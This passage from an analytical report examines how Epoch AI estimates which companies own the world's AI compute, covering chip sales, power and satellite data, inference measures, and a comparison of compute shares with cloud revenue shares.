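A hyperscaler whose spending implies a million chips at the average price is therefore credited with 1.03 to 1.06 million. Nvidia's 50% is a share of revenue, while h is a share of chips, which is slightly higher if hyperscalers pay less per chip. Allowing for that changes the upper factor from 1.056 to 1.053. Either way, the correction is small compared with the uncertainty about prices.

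### What the ranges cover

None of these inputs is exact, so Epoch AI gives most of them a range and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws a value for each input, such as the Nvidia total or Meta's share of it, and calculates the holdings from those values. It repeats this thousands of times. The published estimate is the median result, and the published range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. For most ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the dataset behind the ownership figures, the top is about twice the bottom.

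Two companies' ranges can overlap even when there's little doubt which company owns more. Suppose Nvidia has sold between 10 and 14 million H100e, and one company holds 20% to 22% of them while another holds 17% to 19%. The first owns 2.0 to 3.1 million and the second 1.7 to 2.7 million. The ranges overlap only because the total is uncertain. Both companies' holdings are shares of the same total, so the first owns more whatever that total is. This doesn't hold when comparing a company that relies on Nvidia with one that makes its own chips, because an error in one estimate may not appear in the other.

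### CoreWeave, the best-documented fleet

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, sells almost nothing except AI computing, and its March 2025 prospectus described its fleet in unusual detail. The company had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. Epoch AI divided the increase of 290 megawatts by the increase of 197,000 GPUs and got 1,472 watts per GPU, including each GPU's share of the power for other computing equipment. A separate calculation from server specifications gave 1,454 watts.

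In 2025 CoreWeave disclosed its power capacity but not its GPU count, so Epoch AI estimated the count from the capacity, which rose by 490 megawatts to 850 megawatts by the end of the year. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought Nvidia's models in about the same proportions as other customers outside China, and that the newer models needed 2,080 to 2,258 watts each. On those assumptions, the added capacity could power about 247,000 more GPUs. That brings the running fleet to an estimated 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100e, with a range of only 758,000 to 805,000 H100e.

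CoreWeave's revenue provides a check on the estimate of its chip holdings. If customers rented 80% of the estimated fleet's available hours, at $2 an hour for each Hopper chip and $3 for each Blackwell, CoreWeave would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025. It reported $5.1 billion. A second check uses the large data centre in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle supplies OpenAI. At Abilene's ratio of computing power to electrical power, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would support 734,000 H100e, 6% less than the estimate.

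The revenue check depends on the assumed rental prices. If actual prices were 10% higher, the same revenue would fit a fleet about 9% smaller. The mix of chip models for 2025 comes from Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's sales, so this fleet estimate isn't fully independent of the rest of the dataset. Still, most of the calculation is based on the company's own chip counts and megawatts, which isn't true of any hyperscaler.

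Epoch AI adds the chips CoreWeave had probably bought but not yet switched on, which brings CoreWeave's total to 520,000 GPUs, or 852,000 H100e. Epoch AI's written account puts the addition at 79,000 GPUs, but its totals rise by only about 23,000 GPUs, or 71,000 H100e, so the 79,000 is probably a count of H100e. On these totals, about 8% of the computing power CoreWeave owned was not yet switched on.

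### Oracle and the buyers of AMD chips

There is much less evidence for Oracle. Bloomberg's analysts didn't cover it, so its estimated 5% share of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 is based on Omdia's figure of 125,000 Hoppers. For 2025, Epoch AI relied on capital spending. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November, roughly half of what Meta spent in 2025, which would suggest about 6% of Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI raised this to 7–8% because Oracle leases its buildings and says the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes to equipment.

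The Abilene site offers a rough check on Oracle's estimated 7–8% share. That share means Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Abilene had about 250,000 installed by September. It's plausible that half of Oracle's new chips went to its largest customer's main site, but an Oracle share of 5% or 10% would also be plausible on this evidence.

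Omdia is also the main source for the customers of AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in selling AI chips on the open market. It estimated that Meta accounted for about half of purchases of AMD's main AI chip in 2024, Microsoft for 30% and Oracle for just over 10%. Epoch AI treats the Meta and Microsoft figures as high estimates, since it would be unusual for two buyers to take 80% of a product. For 2025, it estimates Meta's share at 30% to 60%.

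Errors in the AMD shares matter little because AMD's volumes are small. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, published in January 2026, add up to about a million H100e from AMD by September 2025. If Meta's share of those chips is wrong by ten percentage points, the estimate of its holdings is off by about 100,000 H100e, or half a per cent of the world total. A mistake in Omdia's figures would matter more for Nvidia chips, where they are used to help estimate the shares of all five hyperscalers.

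### Chips that Google and Amazon design

Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it has. Epoch AI infers the number from the accounts of Broadcom, the company that turns Google's designs into finished chips and handles their manufacture. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2025 financial year. About 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom processors. Google accounted for perhaps 90% of the custom processor revenue, or roughly $12 billion.

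No price list exists for TPUs. Epoch AI adds up what the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly probably cost, then applies Broadcom's likely profit margin:

price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − margin)

At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. At 50% it sells for $2,000, so the same spending buys 25% more chips. Epoch AI allows for margins from 50% to 65%.

The estimate of Google's holdings depends most on which TPU versions it bought, because newer ones provide far more computing power per dollar. The table combines Epoch AI's prices with its conversions to H100e.

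| TPU version | Estimated price | H100e per chip | H100e per $1 billion spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $2,700 | 0.20 | about 70,000 |
| v5p | $6,000 | 0.46 | about 80,000 |
| v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | about 230,000 |
| v7 | $11,700 | 2.33 | about 200,000 |

Google publishes little about its mix of TPU versions, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions to have Google adopting new versions sooner. Its estimates of the number of TPUs and their cost rose by only 5% and 3%, but its estimate of their total computing power rose by 36%. It now puts Google's TPUs at just under 4 million H100e, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. They make up most of the roughly 5 million H100e that Google owns.

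The estimate for Amazon's Trainium chips needed a bigger correction. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based on two large data centres that serve Anthropic. In a note in the January data, it said it was relatively confident that the total was above 2 million. In February Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI adopted that figure the next month. The 1.1 million chips it removed amounted to about 740,000 H100e, nearly 4% of the world total.

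A published range covers only the uncertainty the modeller thought to include. The current range for Google's TPUs runs from about 20% below the central estimate to 15% above it, but these two revisions moved estimates by 36% and 44%. Both revisions came early in the dataset's life, and the Trainium figure is now based on Amazon's own count, though the TPU figure still has no company count to support it.

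### How errors pass into the shares

Chip counts are mostly another revenue measure, taken one step further up the supply chain. They start from what Amazon or Microsoft paid Nvidia or Broadcom, whereas cloud revenue shares record what customers paid Amazon or Microsoft. Comparing the two measures isn't circular, because the payments are different and often made in different years. But agreement between them is less convincing than agreement between revenue and a physical count would be, especially as Omdia contributes to both measures.

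An error in Nvidia's average price changes every customer's estimated Nvidia total by the same percentage, so their order stays the same. It affects Google differently because Google relies mostly on TPUs. Suppose the world has 20 million H100e, including 13 million from Nvidia chips, and Google owns 25% of the total, with 4 million from TPUs and 1 million from Nvidia chips. If Nvidia's real prices were 10% lower than assumed, it would have sold 11% more chips than estimated, and Google's share would fall to about 24%.

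The TPU range matters more. Google would own about 21% of the world total if its TPUs amount to 3.1 million H100e, and about 27% if they amount to 4.5 million.

The sales estimates leave out Meta's MTIA chips, Microsoft's Maia, Intel's Gaudi and the products of start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks these make up less than 10% of the world's AI compute, based on limited research into each company and on supplies of components such as memory. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips, but most of these are probably older models far weaker than an H100.

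If the missing chips were a full 10% of the true total, the five hyperscalers' share would change from 71% to 64% if they owned none of those chips, or to 74% if they owned all of them. Since two of the missing chip families belong to Meta and Microsoft, the omission probably slightly understates those two companies' holdings.

### Who counts as the owner

Outside investors own part of xAI's second large data centre, Colossus 2, but Epoch AI attributes all the chips there to xAI. At Abilene, Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, two other firms own or partly own the site, and OpenAI is the tenant. Epoch AI counts the chips as Oracle's.

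Until the end of 2025, every TPU could be counted as Google's. Then Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of TPUv7 chips from Broadcom. It plans to install a gigawatt of them in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to about 600,000 chips, or 10% to 20% of the year's expected TPU production. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes Broadcom's chief executive as saying that shipments for Anthropic are increasing, along with custom chips for OpenAI and Meta.

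These purchases may not make Anthropic the sole owner of the chips. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to provide more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. It closed the first $35 billion of financing, for Anthropic's gigawatt, in June 2026. The owner could be the developer, the investors or a company they set up together, depending on how such deals divide the rights, so anyone who attributes the chips to a single owner has to choose among them.

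### Sold, delivered and running

Most of the ownership figures count chips once they are sold, so they include many that are not yet running. They leave out Nvidia's unsold and undelivered stock, which Epoch AI puts at $21 billion as of the end of 2025.

When chip sales grow quickly, even a short delay between sale and operation means that a large share of the chips sold are not yet running. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, adjusted for the later cut to Trainium2, they had sold about 12 million by the end of June and 16 million by the end of September. If chips took three to six months to go from sale to operation, only about 12 to 16 million H100e were running at the end of the year.

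No one has measured the average delay. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave's delay fell from about three months in early 2025 to five weeks by the end of the year, partly because idle chips are expensive. For OpenAI's suppliers, its *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes a lag of several months. If most owners were as quick as CoreWeave, more than 16 million would have been running.

The dataset counts chips at different stages for different owners, which can distort their shares. A delay common to all owners would change only the total. It counts the hyperscalers' chips from the sale, but bases xAI's 550,000 H100e mainly on the capacity running at its two largest sites. Epoch AI acknowledges that counting running capacity usually understates what xAI owns.

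Retired chips are a smaller source of error. Epoch AI doesn't subtract them, but all the chips sold in 2022 and 2023 come to about 1.6 million H100e. Even if owners had scrapped all of those, the total would be only 8% lower.

### Why Epoch AI's headline figures differ

Epoch AI's published figures for concentration range from about 60% to 71%. They measure different things or come from different versions of the data.

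| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| around 60% | The five hyperscalers' share of Nvidia compute alone |
| about two-thirds | The five hyperscalers' share of all AI compute, apparently before a correction in April 2026 |
| 71% | The five hyperscalers' share of all AI compute, after the correction |
| about 66% | The share of the same companies without Oracle, after the correction (derived below) |

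The five have a smaller share of Nvidia's chips than of all chips because Google and Amazon keep the chips they design, while many smaller companies buy from Nvidia.

The difference between two-thirds and 71% probably comes from a correction, not new purchases. In a newsletter post about the new dataset, Epoch AI wrote that the five companies controlled "about two-thirds" of the world's compute. On 15 April Epoch AI (2026) reported that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, under Oracle and under "Other", which had inflated the world total by about a million H100e, or 5%. If the five own 14.2 million H100e, they have 68% of a total of 21 million and 71% of a total of 20 million, so the correction is large enough to explain almost all of the difference. The order of events is less certain. The announcement is dated 6 April, before the correction was reported, but already gives over 70%.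 Epoch AI may have updated that text later.

Epoch AI puts the figure at 71% for the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The estimate for early 2024 was previously 60%, so comparing that older estimate with the new 71% would exaggerate the increase.

The double counting also gives an idea of Oracle's size. Its Nvidia chips come to about a million H100e, or 5% of the world total, so the other four companies own about 66%. The corrected figure for four companies is nearly the same as the uncorrected figure for five, so "two-thirds" could refer to either. Later in April, Epoch AI added an estimate of chips smuggled to China, but its charts leave them out unless a user chooses to include them.

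### What is known about 2026

The 71% figure only goes up to the end of 2025 because Epoch AI had not finished its estimates for the next quarter when it made the calculation. Its sales data are more recent. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, last updated on 24 November 2026, reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter. Their combined compute was 2 million H100e, twice the second-quarter total and about half of all the TPU compute Google had accumulated by the end of 2025. Anthropic now buys TPUs too, so sales figures are no longer enough to work out how many TPUs Google owns.

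In October, Epoch AI also published a dataset built from customs records and domestic production, which don't depend on chipmakers' reported revenue. It indicates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Customs records show where chips went, but not which companies own them.

Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts Nvidia GPUs by owner or operator and separates those deployed from those still being installed or only announced. It excludes TPUs and Trainium chips, so it misses most of Google's holdings.

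The end-of-2025 figures are going out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Chipmakers sold more than 10 million H100e in 2025. At that rate, they would sell more than 25 million in 2026, which is more than the whole stock at the end of 2025. The ranking of owners could therefore change within a year.

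## Do power, data-centre and inference measures agree with the chip counts?

Data centres provide evidence about chip holdings that doesn't depend on chipmakers' accounts or what buyers paid. They need electricity and cooling roughly in proportion to the chips inside, and permits and satellite images contain evidence of both. Anyone who knows a site's power capacity and the type of chip it holds can estimate its computing power.

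### From megawatts to chips

A power figure for a data centre can mean several things. Chip power is the rated maximum draw of the AI chips alone. IT power adds the rest of the computing equipment, such as ordinary processors and networking. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its dataset of data centres starts from IT power:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × overhead)

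The overhead is the IT power a site needs for each watt of chip power. Epoch AI uses 1.74 for chips from companies other than Nvidia. To get facility power, it multiplies IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence about the site.

Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, has 1,037 megawatts of IT power, more than any other known AI data centre. Suppose it holds only Trainium2 chips, which Epoch AI rates at 500 watts and 0.674 H100e each.

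- 500 watts × 1.74 = 870 watts of IT power per chip
- 1,037 million watts ÷ 870 watts ≈ 1.19 million chips
- 1.19 million chips × 0.674 ≈ 803,000 H100e

Epoch AI's own estimate for the site is 818,000 H100e, about 2% higher.

Confusing the kinds of power causes much larger errors. New Carlisle's facility power is about 1,244 megawatts, and using it in place of IT power would give 964,000 H100e, which is 20% too high. Dividing facility power by chip power, with no allowance for overhead, would give nearly 1.7 million, about twice the correct figure. This fits the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *FAQ* that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips.

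Electricity use also understates a data centre's capacity. According to Epoch AI, AI data centres typically draw an average of 60% to 80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

Even accurate megawatt figures are a poor way to compare companies' computing capacity, because chips differ in how much computing they do per watt. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for the four known sites with the most computing capacity.

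| Site | Owner | IT power (megawatts) | Computing power (H100e) | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |

Amazon's site ranks first in electrical power but third in computing power. Megawatts also understate growth in computing power, since newer chips do more with each watt. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew about fourfold.

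### Measuring a site from above

Epoch AI looks for AI data centres in news reports, company announcements and satellite images. These sites give off so much heat that their cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and their fans, and estimates how much heat they can remove, which it uses to estimate IT power. It also estimates power from air-quality permits for backup generators, and sometimes a company announces its capacity or chip count.

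At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model estimated their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Few sites allow such a clean test. Where Epoch AI had some other reference value, the model's estimates ranged from 77% to 118% of it, but Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same data. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The model can also be badly wrong if someone misidentifies the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building that size.

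Outsiders can't easily repeat the satellite-image analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to read the images. SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies.

A bigger limitation for checking ownership is that satellite images can't show which chips are inside a building. When Epoch AI lacks direct evidence, it infers the chip type from its own ownership estimates, assuming that chips start running a quarter after their sale. For example, it would assume that a Google site opening in early 2026 holds a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7. Per watt, a TPUv6e provides nearly three times the computing power of a TPUv5p, so the same building could hold very different amounts of compute depending on its chips. The mix of TPU versions is also the weakest part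 of the sales-based estimate for Google, and satellite images do little to determine it.

The chip counts also depend partly on data-centre evidence, since Epoch AI's ownership figures for xAI and, in part, Amazon come from its analysis of their data centres. Epoch AI avoids circular calculations by using only the independent parts of each dataset, but that leaves no independent check on the xAI figures. The site evidence for Amazon has been unreliable, since Epoch AI later had to cut the Trainium2 estimate based on it.

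### The sites nobody has counted

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study, was an earlier attempt to count machines directly. It used public reports to build a dataset that Epoch AI describes as covering more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. The study estimated that the dataset captured 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. It described the dataset's overall distribution as broadly representative but warned that coverage varied among companies, sectors and types of hardware. With at least 80% of the performance missing, that variation could easily change how owners rank.

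Epoch AI's data-centre dataset covers much more, and its coverage has been rising quickly. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that in July 2026 it included more than 60 sites with about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of the AI compute deployed worldwide. Those figures don't fit together very well, because they imply that about 44 million H100e were running worldwide, but at the recent rate of growth chipmakers would have sold only about 31 million by the end of June. The 12 million probably included sites still under construction.

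By 3 December the dataset had 96 sites, and Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. This percentage can't confirm the chip counts, because Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the compute at these sites by a total from its chip sales data. If the sales total is too high, the coverage will look too low.

The sites do set a minimum for chip sales. Together they have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. At around 1,000 H100e per megawatt, a little below the average for the four sites in the table, they would hold about 15 million H100e, and chipmakers must have sold at least that many. Estimated sales had reached about 20 million by the end of 2025 and have grown by many more since. They are therefore above the minimum, but they would be above it even if they were much too high. CoreWeave's disclosed megawatts agree with its estimated chip holdings to within 6%, which is a stricter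 test but covers a much smaller fleet.

Missing sites distort company shares when the dataset covers some companies better than others:

apparent share = true share × (coverage of the company ÷ coverage of the world)

Suppose two companies each own 12% of the world's compute. The dataset covers 60% of one company's compute, 25% of the other's and 46% of the world's. The first would appear to own 15.7% and the second 6.5%.

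Several gaps probably affect some companies more than others. The dataset consists mostly of American sites and, with some exceptions, leaves out those that opened before 2024, so it will especially undercount companies with older or foreign data centres. It also misses many sites under 100 megawatts. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outdoor cooling fans, yet one building can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Adding up the known sites by owner would therefore probably understate Amazon's capacity.

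### Equal in H100e, unequal for inference

All these estimates are expressed in H100e, a unit based on 8-bit arithmetic. The unit suits training reasonably well because, as far as Epoch AI knows, most training runs for leading models use 8-bit numbers. It suits inference less well, because inference more often uses 4-bit numbers and its speed often depends on how fast the chips can read from memory.

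A model handles a request in two stages. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decoding, they produce the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token they read the model's parameters from memory again. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled this for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading them all once takes just under a millisecond.

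If the rack serves 100 requests at once, each with a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, Epoch AI's formulas give about 150 milliseconds for the arithmetic and about 920 for reading from memory. The two can overlap, so the batch takes about 920 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units are idle for most of that time.

A second rack with the same arithmetic performance but memory half as fast would have the same H100e count, but it would produce about 54,000 tokens a second, compared with about 109,000 for the first. The difference would disappear if each rack served several thousand of these requests at once, because arithmetic would then be the limit for both. Both token rates are theoretical maximums. When Epoch AI compared its model with real tests, it found that chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed.

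The Institute for Progress explains that Nvidia's H100 and H200 use the same processor, but the H200 has more memory of a more advanced kind and is better at inference. Epoch AI counts each chip as one H100e in its sales data.

Differences between generations can be far larger. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark called AA-AgentPerf, which replays the work of AI coding agents and finds how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives results of 57.5 agents per chip for Nvidia's GB300 system and 1.4 for the H200. The GB300 uses B300 chips, which count as about 2.5 H100e each, so these two fleets are equal on paper:

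| Fleet | Chips | H100e | Coding agents served at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 140,000 |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 100,000 | 2.3 million |

A 16-fold gap is an extreme case. The GB300 probably benefits from 4-bit arithmetic and from the fast links that join its 72 chips, and an older chip that can barely meet the speed target will serve very few agents. According to SemiAnalysis, coding agents are demanding because their long sessions fill the chips' memory and the system has to keep moving stored data between machines. The gap would be smaller for a chatbot answering short questions.

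The same benchmark also reports agents per megawatt, so it again matters which power is being measured. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* uses the power that the chips draw during the test. The H200 results imply about 540 watts per chip, compared with a rating of 700. Multiplying agents per megawatt by a site's facility power would give more than twice as many agents as the site could serve.

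Epoch AI's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Li applied the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. By that measure, H100e misses a large part of the growth in inference capacity.

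But six months earlier *Is a compute crunch coming?* had reached a different conclusion. It found that memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and arithmetic performance 3.4-fold, but concluded that inference capacity for a fixed model and type of request was growing 3.4-fold, in line with arithmetic. The two results suggest that the choice of workload and method matters a lot. One reason to expect this, given in *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), is that agents differ widely in how much memory and bandwidth they need for a given amount of arithmetic. An inference-based unit would be more relevant than H100e to some questions, but it wouldn't give one ranking for all of them.

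### Could the order of owners change?

At the end of 2025, Google owned about 5 million H100e. Based on estimated shares of Nvidia and AMD sales, plus Amazon's own chips, Microsoft owned roughly 3 million, Amazon and Meta 2 to 2.5 million each, and Oracle about 1 million.

Google's lead over Microsoft looks fairly safe. About 4 million of Google's H100e are TPUs, so Microsoft would overtake it only if a TPU were less than half as useful as an Nvidia chip with the same H100e. The gaps in AA-AgentPerf are much wider than that, so Microsoft could be ahead for a particular kind of inference. A Microsoft lead overall seems unlikely, given how much of its own work Google runs on TPUs.

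Amazon and Meta are too close to rank with confidence. Counting megawatts would favour Amazon, whose Trainium2 chips need more power per H100e. Counting inference capacity might favour Meta, because it increased its share of Nvidia's sales in 2025 and so probably has a newer fleet.

Site evidence is most useful for Oracle and SpaceX, where it is more recent than the ownership estimates. Oracle's Abilene site now has about as much computing power as all the Nvidia chips Oracle owned at the end of 2025. Colossus 2 has twice as much computing power as Epoch AI attributed to all of xAI at that date. SpaceX may therefore have caught up with Oracle during 2026, but we would need to count both companies' other sites to know.

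## How far apart are revenue shares and compute shares?

The fourth quarter of 2025 is the latest quarter for which both measures cover all the large companies. Synergy Research Group published revenue shares for the three leaders, and CRN listed those of the smaller companies. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch AI's figures for the compute held by the five hyperscalers, and Epoch AI's methodology gives those for CoreWeave and xAI. The compute shares assume a world total of 20 million H100e.

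| Owner | Share of cloud revenue | Owned compute (million H100e) | Share of owned compute | Compute share ÷ revenue share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 28% | 2.5 | 12% | 0.4 |
| Microsoft | 21% | 3.45 | 17% | 0.8 |
| Google | 14% | 5.0 | 25% | 1.8 |
| Oracle | 3% | 1.05 | 5% | 1.8 |
| CoreWeave | about 1.3% | 0.85 | 4% | 3.3 |
| Meta | none | 2.25 | 11% | – |
| xAI | under 1% | 0.55 | 3% | – |
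| Chinese companies | about 11% | 1.05 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Everyone else | about 22% | 3.3 | 17% | 0.8 |

(CoreWeave's revenue share comes from dividing its $1.5 billion of quarterly revenue by the market total. The calculations below use the holdings, not the rounded shares.)

Network World is a second-hand source and made at least one mistake. It wrote that Amazon's compute is split about equally between AMD chips and Trainium, but Epoch AI knows of no major AMD purchases by Amazon. Network World probably meant Nvidia. The article also predates the correction for double counting, but Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) indicates that the correction did not change the named companies' holdings. Those holdings total 14.25 million H100e, or 71% of 20 million, the same share Epoch AI published after the correction.

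Amazon had twice Google's share of cloud revenue but half as much AI compute, so Google owned about four times as much compute per percentage point of revenue share. Microsoft came second on both measures, so the order of the top three by revenue is reversed on compute.

Meta was the fourth-largest owner and had no cloud revenue. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, confirmed in July 2026 that the company was exploring the sale of AI compute (Dina 2026, *Zuckerberg*). If Meta went ahead, it would appear in the revenue rankings without having bought more chips. Something similar has happened with xAI, which owned about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 but wasn't among the twenty cloud companies CRN listed. By the third quarter of 2026, its new parent, SpaceX, had 3% of cloud revenue.

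Chinese companies' estimated share of AI compute, by contrast, is smaller than their share of cloud revenue. Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, Baidu, China Telecom and China Unicom together took about 11% of cloud revenue, while Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI compute. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e for 2024 and 2025. Including them would raise the Chinese share of compute to between 7% and 13%, and the top of that range would close the gap.

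Roughly 30 percentage points would have to move between companies to turn the revenue shares into the compute shares. Google and Meta would each gain about 11 points, CoreWeave and xAI nearly 3 each, and Oracle about 2. This total is a minimum, because differences among the companies in the last two rows of the table cancel out.

### Similar concentration, different companies

| Companies counted | Combined share of revenue | Combined share of compute |
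|---|---|---|
| Largest one | 28% | 25% |
| Largest two | 49% | 42% |
| Largest three | 63% | 55% |
| Largest four | 67% | 66% |
| Largest five | 70% | 71% |

The five-company ratios are almost identical, partly by coincidence. Revenue shares drop steeply after the third company, from Google's 14% to Alibaba's 4%, but compute shares don't, because Meta owns nearly as much compute as Amazon. The two measures therefore agree only once the count includes a fourth company. The groups of five also differ, with Alibaba in the revenue group and Meta in its place in the compute group.

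Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the top three on both measures. Their combined 63% share of cloud revenue overstates the share of AI compute they own by about eight points. That is a fairly small error for such a rough estimate, but only because larger errors for individual companies partly offset each other. Revenue share overstates Amazon's share of compute by more than 15 points and understates Google's by 11.

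The HHI gives a similar picture. On revenue, the five largest companies contribute

28² + 21² + 14² + 4² + 3² = 1,446

Four companies with 2% each add 16, and eleven with about 1% each add 11, for a total of 1,473. The remaining 11% of the market belongs to companies too small to affect the index much. Rounding has a larger effect. The index would be about 1,390 if every published share were at the bottom of its rounding range and about 1,570 if every share were at the top.

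On compute, the seven owners with individual estimates contribute

25² + 17.25² + 12.5² + 11.25² + 5.25² + 4.25² + 2.75² ≈ 1,260

The minimum is about 1,260, which assumes that thousands of small owners share the 22% held by Chinese companies and "everyone else". Nobody knows exactly how that 22% is divided. The index would be highest if as few companies as possible owned it. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia compute, so a company not listed separately shouldn't own more than CoreWeave's 4.25%. Three companies of that size and one slightly smaller would account for the 16.5% outside China and add 68 points to the index. A single Chinese owner with 5.25% would add another 28, bringing the index to about 1,355.

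The true index is probably close to the floor. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined, so those 15 would average less than 0.3% of the world's compute each. Tesla, one of the few other owners to publish a figure, reported training capacity of 120,000 H100e in September 2025, or 0.6% of the world's compute. Even if one company owned all the compute outside China that Epoch AI hasn't assigned, which is impossible, the index would rise only to about 1,560.

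Uncertainty about Google's TPUs has a larger effect than the unknown owners do. The floor falls to about 1,160 if TPUs are at the bottom of Epoch AI's range and rises to about 1,320 if they are at the top.

Compute therefore looks slightly less concentrated than revenue. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same HHI. The result is 6.8 for revenue and between 7.4 and 7.9 for compute. That difference is too small to rely on, given the errors in both sets of figures.

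### Could errors in the estimates restore the revenue order?

Google almost certainly has less cloud revenue than Amazon. Google Cloud reported $17.7 billion in revenue for the fourth quarter of 2025, including the office software that Synergy excludes, while Amazon's AWS reported $35.6 billion. Using Omdia's market share estimates instead of Synergy's would make the mismatch with compute larger, because Omdia put Google's share at only 11% in the previous quarter.

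The compute estimates are much less certain than the revenue shares, so correcting an error in them might make the two rankings match. Epoch AI's methodology indicates plausible limits for some of the main inputs. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon bought about 9% of Nvidia's output in 2025 and considers a share as high as 15% unlikely. The table combines the 15% figure with the bottom of the TPU range and the lowest plausible shares for Microsoft (18%) and Google (5%). It adds these changes one at a time, all in Amazon's favor, and assumes that Nvidia sold 10 million H100e that year, which is probably a little high.

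| Assumption, added to those above it | Google (million H100e) | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | 5.0 | 3.45 | 2.5 |
| Google's TPUs at the bottom of their range | 4.1 | 3.45 | 2.5 |
| Amazon bought 15% of Nvidia's 2025 output | 4.1 | 3.45 | 3.1 |
| Microsoft bought 18% | 4.1 | 3.15 | 3.1 |
| Google bought 5% | 3.7 | 3.15 | 3.1 |

With all these errors at once, Amazon would almost match Microsoft but remain 600,000 H100e behind Google. Microsoft and Amazon could conceivably swap second and third place. But the compute ranking would match the revenue ranking, with Amazon first and Google third, only if the errors were much larger than Epoch AI considers plausible.

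Epoch AI's two large revisions, to its figures for TPUs and Trainium2, also suggest how large the errors could be. Without them, Google would have about 3.9 million H100e and Amazon 3.2 million. Google would still be first, with Microsoft between it and Amazon.

The H100e conversions, which Epoch AI calls approximate, could also be inaccurate. But for Google's compute total to fall to Amazon's, its TPUs would have to deliver less than 40% of their rated performance while Amazon's Trainium chips delivered all of theirs. That might be true of a particular workload, but it's hard to believe across everything these companies run.

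### A scenario for compute offered for rent

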